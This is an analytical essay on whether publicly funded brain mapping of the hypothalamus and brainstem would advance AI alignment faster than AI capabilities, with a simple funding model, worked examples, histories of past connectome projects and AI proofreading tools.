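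The information missing from a connectome also supports Byrnes. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the rules by which synapses change over hours or days are the hardest part of the brain to model. To observe these rules directly, researchers would have to measure the same synapses repeatedly in an intact brain, but electron microscopy and expansion microscopy both destroy the tissue. The rules also depend on chemistry inside the cell, which is one reason lost sleep and some sedatives impair memory.

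Byrnes is probably right that a connectome alone would not reveal the cortical algorithm. But he supports mapping partly because he thinks the cortex data would teach AI builders very little, while Marblestone, one of the two people asking for the funding, supports it partly because he thinks the data would teach us a lot. A funder who finds Byrnes reassuring should know about this disagreement.

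### Are innate circuits easier to read?

Byrnes also says that wiring maps would be extremely helpful for understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem. The worm *C. elegans* should be a favourable test of this, because its nervous system is tiny and the wiring is largely innate. Biologists have had its wiring map, or connectome, for nearly four decades. Yet the most advanced simulation of the worm reproduces only basic movements, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, and nobody has a faithful copy of its nervous system.

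The fruit fly is more encouraging than the worm, since early simulations based on its connectome show promise for particular circuits. Byrnes also thinks a worm may be harder to emulate than a human brain in some respects. But the worm shows that innate wiring can remain hard to understand long after researchers have mapped it.

If cortical maps reveal little about learning, the research would do little harm by speeding up AI capabilities. The benefit could still be small, because it depends on what the research reveals about the hypothalamus and brainstem.

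### Tools that work on any tissue

A microscope built for the hypothalamus works equally well on the cortex. Developers tested the newest methods on the learning subsystem first, using PRISM's barcodes on the hippocampus and LICONN's expansion gel on the cortex. Flourish, the startup that hopes to learn from cortical columns, already plans to map wiring with electron microscopes.

Lower prices would help everyone who wants a brain map, whichever region they study. Marblestone hopes for a fall like the one in DNA sequencing. As he told Patel, the first human genome cost roughly $3 billion, or about a dollar per letter of DNA. The price then dropped about a million-fold in ten years because companies found ways to read huge numbers of fragments at once. Anyone could use the cheaper machines for any purpose, and the same would probably be true of cheaper connectomics.

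IFP counts some of this spillover as a benefit. Its proposal says the maps could give the Department of Energy a wiring template for energy-efficient chips that imitate the brain, and that graduate students would receive training in "brain-inspired AI engineering". IFP has good reason to list as many uses as possible in a proposal to Congress, but someone who wants to delay brain-like AGI would count both of these as drawbacks.

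There may also be commercial demand for brain mapping. Marblestone told Patel that AI laboratories had shown little interest when he approached them seven or eight years earlier, though he thought that might have changed. He argued that when companies spend trillions on chips, it makes sense to spend a few billion dollars to learn, for example, why brains use so little energy. This is a good argument for raising money, but the benefit it describes is to AI capabilities.

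How much harm the tools could do depends largely on whether extra cortical maps would help people build AGI. Byrnes thinks they would hardly help, in which case it doesn't matter much that the maps become cheap. If Marblestone is right that they would narrow down the learning algorithm, the tools could easily cause more spillover than the programme's own maps. A funder can decide which brains its programme maps, but it can't control what other people do with the same technology over the next twenty years.

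A well-funded company could also develop its own tools, so some of the spillover would happen even without public funding. But a public programme could bring that spillover forward by several years if it solved the hard problems in chemistry and tracing that much sooner than the company would have.

### Reward signals as a way to learn faster

A brain map that leaves out the cortex could still help AI builders if the brain's drives contribute to its intelligence. According to Asterisk, Marblestone has thought since 2016 that the brain probably has many specific training signals. AI researchers tend to prefer simple ones, such as a score for predicting the next word. He suspects that evolution gave different brain areas and stages of development different signals, so that a young animal learns things in a useful order.

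Simple innate rules about what to pay attention to could help explain how people learn from far less data than language models do, despite inheriting very little information. The whole human genome comes to about three gigabytes, only part of which concerns the brain, and that is too little to store a trained cortex. But a rule such as "pay attention to faces" might take the equivalent of one line of code, so a thousand such rules would fit easily. If each rule directs the learner towards something worth learning, a small genome could save a great deal of trial and error.

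Patel sums up the idea as "The brain's secret sauce is its reward functions, not its architecture." If so, neuroscientists who map the steering subsystem are mapping the key to the brain's abilities. But Marblestone himself calls the ideas in the interview "ultimately speculation", and an efficient learning algorithm in the cortex could explain the same facts.

Byrnes thinks an AI's goals are almost entirely separate from how it achieves them, and that builders rarely need to know much about the goals to make an AI that can pursue them. He has a useful test for whether safety research is likely to speed up AGI, which is to ask whether AGI could exist without the discovery. If it couldn't, publishing the discovery brings AGI closer, however useful it is for safety. If it could, the discovery might never happen unless safety researchers make it. He puts most work on reward functions in the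 second group, and takes the field's lack of interest as a sign that builders can do without it.

Marblestone sees the same lack of interest as an opportunity. Both views could be partly right, because the steering subsystem contains many drives and some would help a learner much more than others. The table is a rough sorting of these drives, not an experimental result.

| Drive | Would it help a machine learn? | Would it affect how the machine treats people? |
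|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Yes | Very little |
| Play | Yes, by encouraging practice | Somewhat |
| Attention to faces, voices and gaze | Yes, if it learns from people | Indirectly |
| Wish for approval | Yes, if it learns from people | Yes |
| Loneliness | Probably not much | Somewhat |
| Compassion | Probably not much | Yes |

Curiosity is the clearest case of a drive that improves capabilities. AI researchers have already written simple versions of it without drawing on research into the hypothalamus. One version rewards a program for seeing things it failed to predict, which encourages it to explore. But the program can also get stuck watching random static, which it can never predict. Animals seem to avoid this problem, so engineers might well learn something by studying how.

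It is harder to say whether research on the wish for approval would mainly help safety or capabilities. Byrnes wants to copy this drive for safety reasons, but a child who wants to please knowledgeable adults also learns a lot from them. Marblestone leans towards thinking that the primate cortex already had much of the potential for language, and that human social instincts made it advantageous to expand and use that potential. If he is right, some social drives help explain human intelligence, though compassion seems much safer to study.

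Marblestone also explains why research on social drives might do little to speed up capabilities. Paraphrasing Byrnes, he told Patel that a machine would need far fewer drives to become smart than to acquire human-like ethics. Curiosity and some interest in other people might be enough, and a machine that started out as a language model might need even less. Babies use eye contact to help learn language, but language models learned it from text.

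Some discoveries about social drives would help with both safety and capabilities, whichever drive they concerned. In Byrnes's theory, the brain learns to predict its own innate reactions, which is how the word "spider" can come to frighten someone. Asterisk calls these predictors Thought Assessors and says that any brain-like AGI would need something similar if its drives were to respond to learned ideas. It also describes a possible precedent in the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each sending signals to its own part of the fly's learning centre. An engineer could use the same arrangement, with many specialised training signals instead of one overall score, to train a machine with no social drives.

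### The danger of partial results

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification at the Berkeley Genomics Project, makes the broadest objection to this kind of research. He considers research towards whole brain emulation harmful by default. Whole brain emulation means copying a human brain into a computer accurately enough that the program goes on thinking and learning as that person would. He does think a true emulation could be extremely valuable, since it would have human values and might help protect everyone else from dangerous AI.

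Benson-Tilsen argues that some parts of the brain are much easier to scan or model than others, so researchers will be able to copy some of them long before they can copy a whole person. AI companies could use ordinary machine learning to fill in whatever these partial copies lacked. Finding a replacement part that works is easier than finding one that works the way the human part does, so the result would become more capable without becoming more humane. He suggests that solving 5 to 95 percent of the problem would do harm, and that only solving nearly all of it would do good. Most projects that made real progress would stop somewhere in the harmful range.

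He makes a partial exception for connectomics that doesn't try to work out the brain's learning algorithm, but he is only slightly inclined to think it helps on balance. He also thinks publishing a mouse connectome would probably make it significantly easier to build a partial emulation, such as a copy of the mouse's cortex that is made many times larger and trained. He says he is not remotely an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

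Byrnes largely agrees about whole brain emulation, but not about connectomes. He thinks copying a brain without understanding it is hopelessly impractical. He says even the fastest modern computer could not simulate every transistor in the 1972 game Pong fast enough to play. He also expects a crude copy of a cortex to contain the animal's knowledge but not its ability to work out new things. Language models already apply existing knowledge very well, so such a copy would add little.

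A full copy might be impractical to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates that one human emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Most existing models also leave out learning, so they could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at best. This only partly answers Benson-Tilsen, because a company could use one component without running a faithful emulation.

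Eckersley and Sandberg (2013), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also concluded that the risk probably depends on which research comes first. They thought it might be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them. A brain-mapping programme roughly follows that order, provided its researchers don't go on to study learning rules in the cortex.

Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes also disagree about how much delay in AGI's arrival they would give up for progress on alignment. Byrnes admits that even his ideal connectomics project might bring AGI slightly closer, but he thinks the chance is small enough to accept. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can judge such trade-offs well. Safety researchers have often claimed that their work would speed up AI a little and alignment a lot, and he thinks they and their funders have often been wrong. Byrnes accepts much of this history but thinks each proposal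 should be scrutinized more closely rather than all of them rejected.

Neither Byrnes nor Benson-Tilsen is a neutral judge. Marblestone mentioned to Patel that Byrnes works for Astera, which has its own brain-inspired AGI programme. Benson-Tilsen works on increasing human intelligence, a strategy which depends on AGI arriving late.

Maps of the cortex could speed up AI capabilities, which would do the most harm if AGI is brain-like. Maps of the drives would also be most useful in that case. The high chance that language models reach AGI first therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit to expect from the programme, and is not a reason to think the harm would outweigh the benefit.

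### How to limit the spillover

A funder can reduce different parts of the capabilities risk by choosing which region to map, which species to compare, or whether to pay for analysis instead of new tools.

| Choice | Limits findings about the cortex? | Limits the spread of tools? | Limits useful findings about rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only the hypothalamus and brainstem | Yes, almost entirely | No | No |
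| Compare species with different social lives | Very little | No | Somewhat |
| Fund analysis of social drives instead of tools | Yes | Yes | Somewhat |

The simplest way to avoid revealing how the cortex learns is to leave it out. The IFP programme would publish data on five whole brains, including the cortex. A smaller block of tissue would exclude the cortex, but it would also cut off the cortex's input to the drive circuits.

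Mapping the brain of a small mammal instead of a human does little to hide the learning algorithm. Marblestone wants to map a whole mouse brain but only the steering subsystem of a human brain, which would keep the human cortex out of the data. But he also thinks the mouse cortex is very similar to ours. If the human cortex is mostly a larger version of the same design, a map of the mouse cortex would reveal nearly as much about the algorithm.

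The choice of species could still help researchers focus on the drives that matter for safety. A prairie vole and a mouse both explore, play and look for food, but only the vole forms lasting pairs, so circuits that differ between them are more likely to be involved in social bonding than in curiosity. But anyone interested in curiosity could use the same maps to study the circuits the two species share.

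Paying for analysis avoids most of the problems with tools, and a funder can ask for work on compassion rather than on learning, but progress would be slow. Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem has a few thousand groups of neurons, and that a handful of laboratories carefully characterise about ten of them each year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. He wants connectomes partly to help researchers decide which groups to study first, and having more analysts work on the same papers could not fully replace them.

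As a compromise, the funder could map the hypothalamus with existing electron microscopes, for the $25 million or more estimated earlier. This would not map the cortex and would do little to make mapping it cheaper, but the funder would have to give up the molecular detail that expansion microscopy offers.

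## How far extra funding could change the timing

However well a funder limits the spillover, the money only helps if people understand the drives sooner, and even then they could still understand the cortex first. Suppose neuroscientists would otherwise understand the cortex in 15 years and the drives in 30. A programme that helped them understand the drives three years sooner would narrow the gap from 15 years to 12, but the cortex would still come first.

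Narrowing the gap can help even without closing it, because engineers would need time to turn knowledge of the cortex into a working AGI. If that took ten years, neuroscientists could finish working out the drives up to ten years after the cortex and be in time. Narrowing the gap from 15 years to 12 would then achieve nothing, but narrowing it from 12 to 9 could matter a great deal. Nobody knows how long the engineering would take, and AI that writes code could make it very short.

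### A simple model

Here is a simple formula for how long it takes to understand part of the brain:

T = L + W / r^a

T is the number of years until neuroscientists understand it. L is a fixed delay that money can't shorten. For example, mice need weeks to grow up, and Liu and colleagues had to isolate theirs for five days to see the full effect. W is the number of years the rest of the work would take at today's level of funding. The ratio r is annual spending divided by today's, so it is 1 now and would be 2 if funding doubled.

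The exponent a measures how much extra money speeds up the work. If a is 1, doubling the money halves the time the work takes. If a is 0.5, halving the time takes four times the money, and if a is 0, extra money makes no difference. No amount of spending can bring T below L.

### Why returns diminish

Researchers tend to solve the easy problems first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a theory of research funding on this tendency. If a field's first problem costs $1 million to solve, the second $2 million, the third $4 million, and so on, then the first three cost $7 million in total and the fourth costs another $8 million. Each further discovery therefore requires roughly doubling the field's total spending. Cotton-Barratt calls this the law of logarithmic returns. His companion post, *Part 4* (2015), compares the law with data on drug approvals,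 industrial costs and past research, and finds that the data support it.

The law should apply to fields with many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously. Research on the hypothalamus and brainstem seems to fit, if Byrnes is right about their hundreds of idiosyncratic circuits. But Cotton-Barratt assumes that the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones. Safety researchers care most about compassion and the wish for approval, which are probably among the hardest drives to study, so the first few doublings of funding might mostly lead to explanations of thirst and sleep.

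The law describes a field's total spending, while the exponent a describes its rate of spending, so the law does not give a value for a. In a related post, Cotton-Barratt calculates that an extra dollar brings a solution forward by 1/R years, where R is the field's annual spending in the year when it would otherwise have found the solution. By that rule, an extra $150 million would save 1.5 years if the field were spending $100 million a year at that point, but only half a year if its spending had grown to $300 million a year.

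This rule amounts to setting a at 1, because it assumes that the extra money does as much good as the rest, however quickly people spend it. The true value is probably lower. Cotton-Barratt notes that labour is less flexible than money. A laboratory with twice the budget can't immediately find twice as many people who know how to operate on a mouse's hypothalamus, and two laboratories in a hurry may do the same experiment.

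### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose research on the drives will take 30 years at $100 million a year, including a fixed delay of 6 years, and research on the cortex will take 15 years at $500 million a year, including a fixed delay of 3 years. Let a be 0.5 for both. A funder then gives research on the drives an extra $30 million a year for five years, the same amount IFP wants from Congress.

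During those five years r is 1.3, and the square root of 1.3 is about 1.14, so researchers do 1.14 years' worth of ordinary work each year. The programme therefore saves:

5 × (√1.3 − 1) ≈ 0.70 years

This assumes that the fixed delay falls outside those five years. Money that arrived entirely during the delay would save nothing.

Now suppose that 30 percent of the money spills over, so that it helps research on the cortex as much as an extra $9 million a year would. Because that field already spends $500 million, the effect is small:

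5 × (√1.018 − 1) ≈ 0.045 years, or 16 days

The gap narrows from 15 years to about 14.3. The order would not change if the estimates of 30 and 15 years were exact, but both are very uncertain. Suppose each follows a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 0.7, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the true time is between half and twice the estimate. If the two errors are independent, the chance that the drives come first is 24.2 percent without the programme and 24.8 percent with it.

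In that calculation, the time needed to understand the drives falls by the same percentage whether the work proves easy or hard. If the programme saved the full 0.7 years in every case, the chance would rise to about 25.3 percent.

The order matters only if the AGI that people build is brain-like. If there is a 20 percent chance of that, the gain from spending $150 million falls from 0.66 percentage points to 0.13, or about 1 in 760. Someone would still have to turn the knowledge into a reward function and persuade the AGI's builders to use it.

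The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Drives sooner by | Cortex sooner by | Chance that drives come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.70 years | 16 days | 24.2% → 24.8% |
| a = 0.25 | 0.34 years | 8 days | 24.2% → 24.5% |
| a = 1 | 1.50 years | 33 days | 24.2% → 25.6% |
| No spillover | 0.70 years | 0 days | 24.2% → 24.9% |
| 100% spillover | 0.70 years | 54 days | 24.2% → 24.6% |
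| First two years lost to setting up | 0.42 years | 10 days | 24.2% → 24.6% |
| Drives have a fixed delay of 12 years, not 6 | 0.70 years | 16 days | 18.8% → 19.3% |

The exponent matters most. Spillover matters less, because cortex research already receives so much money that a little more barely speeds it up. A longer fixed delay makes it less likely that the drives come first, with or without the programme.

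Other funders might also react. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that they don't, but points out that new money can attract other funding or drive it away. If the NIH responded to the programme by moving $15 million a year to other subjects, the drives would arrive only 0.36 years sooner. If early results attracted another $30 million a year, they would arrive 1.3 years sooner.

Reversing the order in the central estimates would take far more money. With no spillover, research on the drives would need about $711 million a year to finish in 15 years, at the same time as research on the cortex. That is $611 million a year more than in the example, or about $9 billion over the period. With 30 percent spillover, no amount would be enough. The gap would be smallest at an extra $2.4 billion a year, when research on the drives would finish about six weeks after research on the cortex. Spending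 more would widen the gap again because research on the cortex has the shorter fixed delay. A funder who wants to reverse the order therefore needs to keep spillover low, even though spillover hardly affects a small programme.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that progress increases smoothly with funding, which is a poor description of mapping a connectome. Cotton-Barratt says that returns may not be logarithmic when a task includes a large, predictable chunk of work. If that chunk costs 1,000 units, a funder who spends 900 gets nothing. A map of half the path from the hypothalamus to the dopamine neurons may likewise be of little use, but a finished map could help every laboratory that studies drives.

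Suppose a finished map would remove a quarter of the 24 years of work on the drives and also bring the cortex forward by a year. The drives would then take 24 years and the cortex 14, which would raise the chance that the drives come first from 24.2 to 29.3 percent. Even if the map had only a one in five chance of being that useful, the expected gain would be about one percentage point, more than in the smooth version. This is probably the strongest argument for a single large dataset over many small grants, though both the quarter and the one in five are guesses.

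In the same example, speeding up research on the cortex narrows the gap from 15 years to 10. But researchers working on all other approaches to alignment lose a year, compared with only 16 days in the original version.

The two arrival times are also unlikely to be independent, because better microscopes, better AI or a long recession would affect research on both the drives and the cortex. If the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the drives come first would fall to 16.1 percent. The programme would raise it to 16.8 percent, about the same gain as before.

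Understanding comes gradually. Engineers might use a rough account of compassion years before neuroscientists fill in the details, or someone might find enough of the cortex's learning algorithm to build an AGI without understanding the rest.

### How long earlier maps took

The fixed delay is easier to check against history than the exponent, though records of past projects have different starting points. Jain and Lichtman say the first connectome of the worm *C. elegans* took a decade, while Januszewski and Rieger say it took 16 years. About forty years later, other researchers finished eight worm connectomes in two years.

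Januszewski and Jain describe the male fruit fly map as the result of a decade-long partnership. Their team and its collaborators released smaller results along the way, including an automatic reconstruction of a female fly's brain in 2019 and a human-checked map of half a female brain in 2020. The other large fly map came from FlyWire, an online project in which scientists and trained proofreaders began correcting an automatic tracing in 2019. They published the finished map of a female brain in October 2024.

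Mapping even small pieces of mammal brain has taken at least as long. Google had been working on connectomics for ten years when it published its map of a fragment of human cortex (Jain, 2024, *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*). MICrONS published its main results in 2025, 13 years after Clay Reid brought electron microscope connectomics to the Allen Institute (Neuroscience News, *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*).

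| Map | Counting from | Published | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worm connectome | Start of mapping | 1986 | 10 to 16 |
| Mouse cell atlases | Start of the work | 2023 | 6 |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | Google's first work on connectomics | 2024 | 10 |
| Female fly (FlyWire) | Start of proofreading | 2024 | 5 |
| Mouse cortex (MICrONS) | Connectomics at the Allen Institute | 2025 | 13 |
| Male fly | Start of the partnership | 2026 | About 10 |

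Some of these figures overstate the delay between a grant and its result. MICrONS started some time after Reid arrived, and Google's team mapped other animals during its ten years. FlyWire's five years, however, leave out the time others spent preparing and imaging the brain. Still, every mammal map in the table took at least six years, while IFP expects a whole mouse connectome in two years.

These times also cover only the mapping. Working out what the circuits do can take decades longer, as it has for the worm. The six-year delay in the worked example may therefore be too short, since the mouse cell atlases took that long and did not explain any drives.

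More encouragingly, later maps take less time. Jain and Lichtman calculate that the eight worm connectomes were mapped forty times faster than the first. Much of that speed-up came from four decades of improvements in technology, so a new programme could not expect a similar gain within five years. But a facility that has mapped one mouse should need less time for the second.

### New researchers or the same ones

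Money speeds up a field more if it brings in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. Neuroscience News calls Reid one of the early founders of electron microscope connectomics, so the Allen Institute was backing someone who already did this work. The NIH's BRAIN Initiative supported several laboratories behind FlyWire, whose other core funders included Wellcome, Google and Amazon. This funding probably let specialists do far more, but it is weak evidence that money brings new people into a field.

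Finished maps may attract more newcomers than grants do. FlyWire lets other laboratories label neurons, and its community has contributed more than 100,000 labels. Someone who studies how flies walk or smell can use the connectome without learning to operate an electron microscope. A map of the hypothalamus might similarly attract people who study algorithms and would never have traced axons themselves.

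Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind FlyWire. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes his plan for a shared imaging pipeline that would map smaller pieces of tissue for researchers who lack the equipment. Bock prefers this to finding another "Mount Everest" of a connectome. If the pipeline accepts requests for the hypothalamus, a laboratory that already studies parenting or loneliness could get a wiring map without anyone founding a new organisation.

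Few people have the skills for this work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even including neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. Not all of them map brains, and many people who map brains have no interest in emulation, but the estimates suggest that a well-funded programme could quickly run out of people to hire. If it hired most of its staff from laboratories that map the cortex, it might even delay work on the cortex a little, which Byrnes would welcome.

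### Would AI do the work anyway?

An extra $30 million a year looks small next to what AI might do for neuroscience, and AI has already done a lot to speed up neuron tracing. PATHFINDER, the system Google uses for this, raises proofreading throughput by up to 84 times compared with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. At best, that would cut Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years of proofreading to about 1,200.

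Software has also become good at finding the errors that remain. Brown and colleagues trained a model that matches human experts at repairing split errors and recognising merge errors. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) used past corrections to rank the places where the male fly's neurons might need rejoining. Proofreaders who followed the ranking could make 90 percent of the repairs with 20 percent of the effort. The software also attached 200,000 loose fragments automatically, work that would have taken a person about four years. Another tracing method, *Probe-EM* (2026), cuts manual proofreading time by a third.

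Merge errors are harder to repair than to find, because repairing them requires knowing exactly where to cut. In *ContactCut*, Ko, Jeong and Wang (2026) tested a program that chooses the cut when given the rough location of a merge error. Judged against past proofreaders' cuts, the program put at least 90 percent of the tissue on the correct side in about 42 percent of the mouse cases and 43 percent of the fly cases. This was better than the other methods they tried, but a person would still have to fix more than half of the errors.

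General-purpose AI models are not yet a substitute for these specialised tools. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol electron microscope images and asked whether two pieces belonged to the same neuron. Without examples, the models scored 63 to 73 percent, where guessing would score 50. Smaller open models trained on expert corrections reached about 95 percent on split errors and 91 percent on merge errors across four species. However, FlyWire's map of a fly brain needed about three million edits, and a 9 percent error rate over that many decisions would leave about 270,000 mistakes.

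The models also worked fairly well on species they were not trained on. Their best scores for recognising merge errors were 77 percent in human tissue and 83 percent in zebrafish, compared with 85 percent in mice and 80 percent in flies, the species used for training. This could help researchers map voles or naked mole-rats, which have no comparable stock of expert corrections. Huang and colleagues still think manual proofreading is unlikely to disappear in the near term.

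Jain and Lichtman expect AI to help explain what circuits do, as well as trace them. They propose that neuroscientists judge their understanding of a circuit by whether a model can simulate its activity and predict the effects of silencing particular neurons. An AI might meet that standard before any human could describe the circuit in words. But engineers would also have to know which of the predicted signals act as rewards, and how strongly.

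Jain and Lichtman say that such a model needs not only a wiring diagram but also the strengths of synapses and the electrical properties of cells, which AI might infer from recordings of neurons in the same tissue. Those recordings are scarce. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method can record every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain, and large recordings from freely moving animals remain limited. This is a problem for research on social drives, because mice must be free to approach, groom and avoid each other. Tracking neuropeptides across a brain is even harder.

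Passive recordings often aren't enough to show how a circuit works, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want experiments that switch neurons on and off. AI can help choose which neurons to test, and robots can run more cages at once, but an experiment that isolates an animal for five days still takes five days. If the next experiment depends on the result, running more cages won't remove the wait.

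Another invented example shows why this matters for the order. Suppose a third of the 24 years of work on the drives is analysis and the rest is experiments on animals, while half of the 12 years of work on the cortex is analysis. If AI made all the analysis ten times faster and changed nothing else, the times would become:

Drives: 6 + 16 + 0.8 = 22.8 years

Cortex: 3 + 6 + 0.6 = 9.6 years

The gap would narrow from 15 years to 13.2, but the chance that the drives come first would fall from 24.2 to 19.1 percent, because the time needed for the cortex would shrink by a larger proportion. Research on the cortex may well involve more analysis, since researchers can test ideas about how it learns by training an artificial network, without using animals. So AI could make the maps much cheaper and still make the drives less likely to come first.

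### Collecting data now or waiting

A donor could also keep the money for a few years. In Cotton-Barratt's comparison, funding research now might produce a solution a year sooner, while waiting earns interest, which the donor should adjust for changes in the cost of research. The cost of mapping a neuron fell 165-fold between the first worm map and recent zebrafish maps, an average of 12 percent a year. At that rate, a donor who waited five years could map nearly twice as many neurons for the same money.

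Falling prices are a weaker reason to wait if others are also paying for the map, because their money would buy more too. An extra $30 million a year would still add 30 percent to a $100 million field, so in the worked example it would save about 0.7 years whether the programme started now or in 2031.

The donor might also wait too long. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) points out that if the world needs a solution early, people will have had less time to work on it, so each extra piece of work is worth more. Funders should therefore give early deadlines more weight than their likelihood and impact alone would justify. But a project has to finish before the deadline. If AI matches the best human researchers within a couple of years, five whole-brain maps will come too late, while a study of existing data or a one-year pilot might finish in time.

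Mapping an animal's brain destroys it, so researchers can only record its activity beforehand. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets with both wiring and activity from one individual as exceptionally rare. Better software could retrace a mouse's neurons from old images, but it could not recover unrecorded activity, such as what those neurons were doing when the mouse met her sister.

Tracing is easier to postpone because it can be done from stored images. FlyWire's proofreaders worked for five years from images that Bock's laboratory had already taken. A funder who is unsure about the timing could pay now for animal experiments, recordings and images of the hypothalamus, and leave most of the tracing until it is cheaper. The main cost of waiting would be storage. If keeping images of a whole mouse brain in the cloud would cost $1 billion, keeping those of a ten-cubic-millimetre hypothalamus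 would cost about $20 million, or less if software compressed them first.
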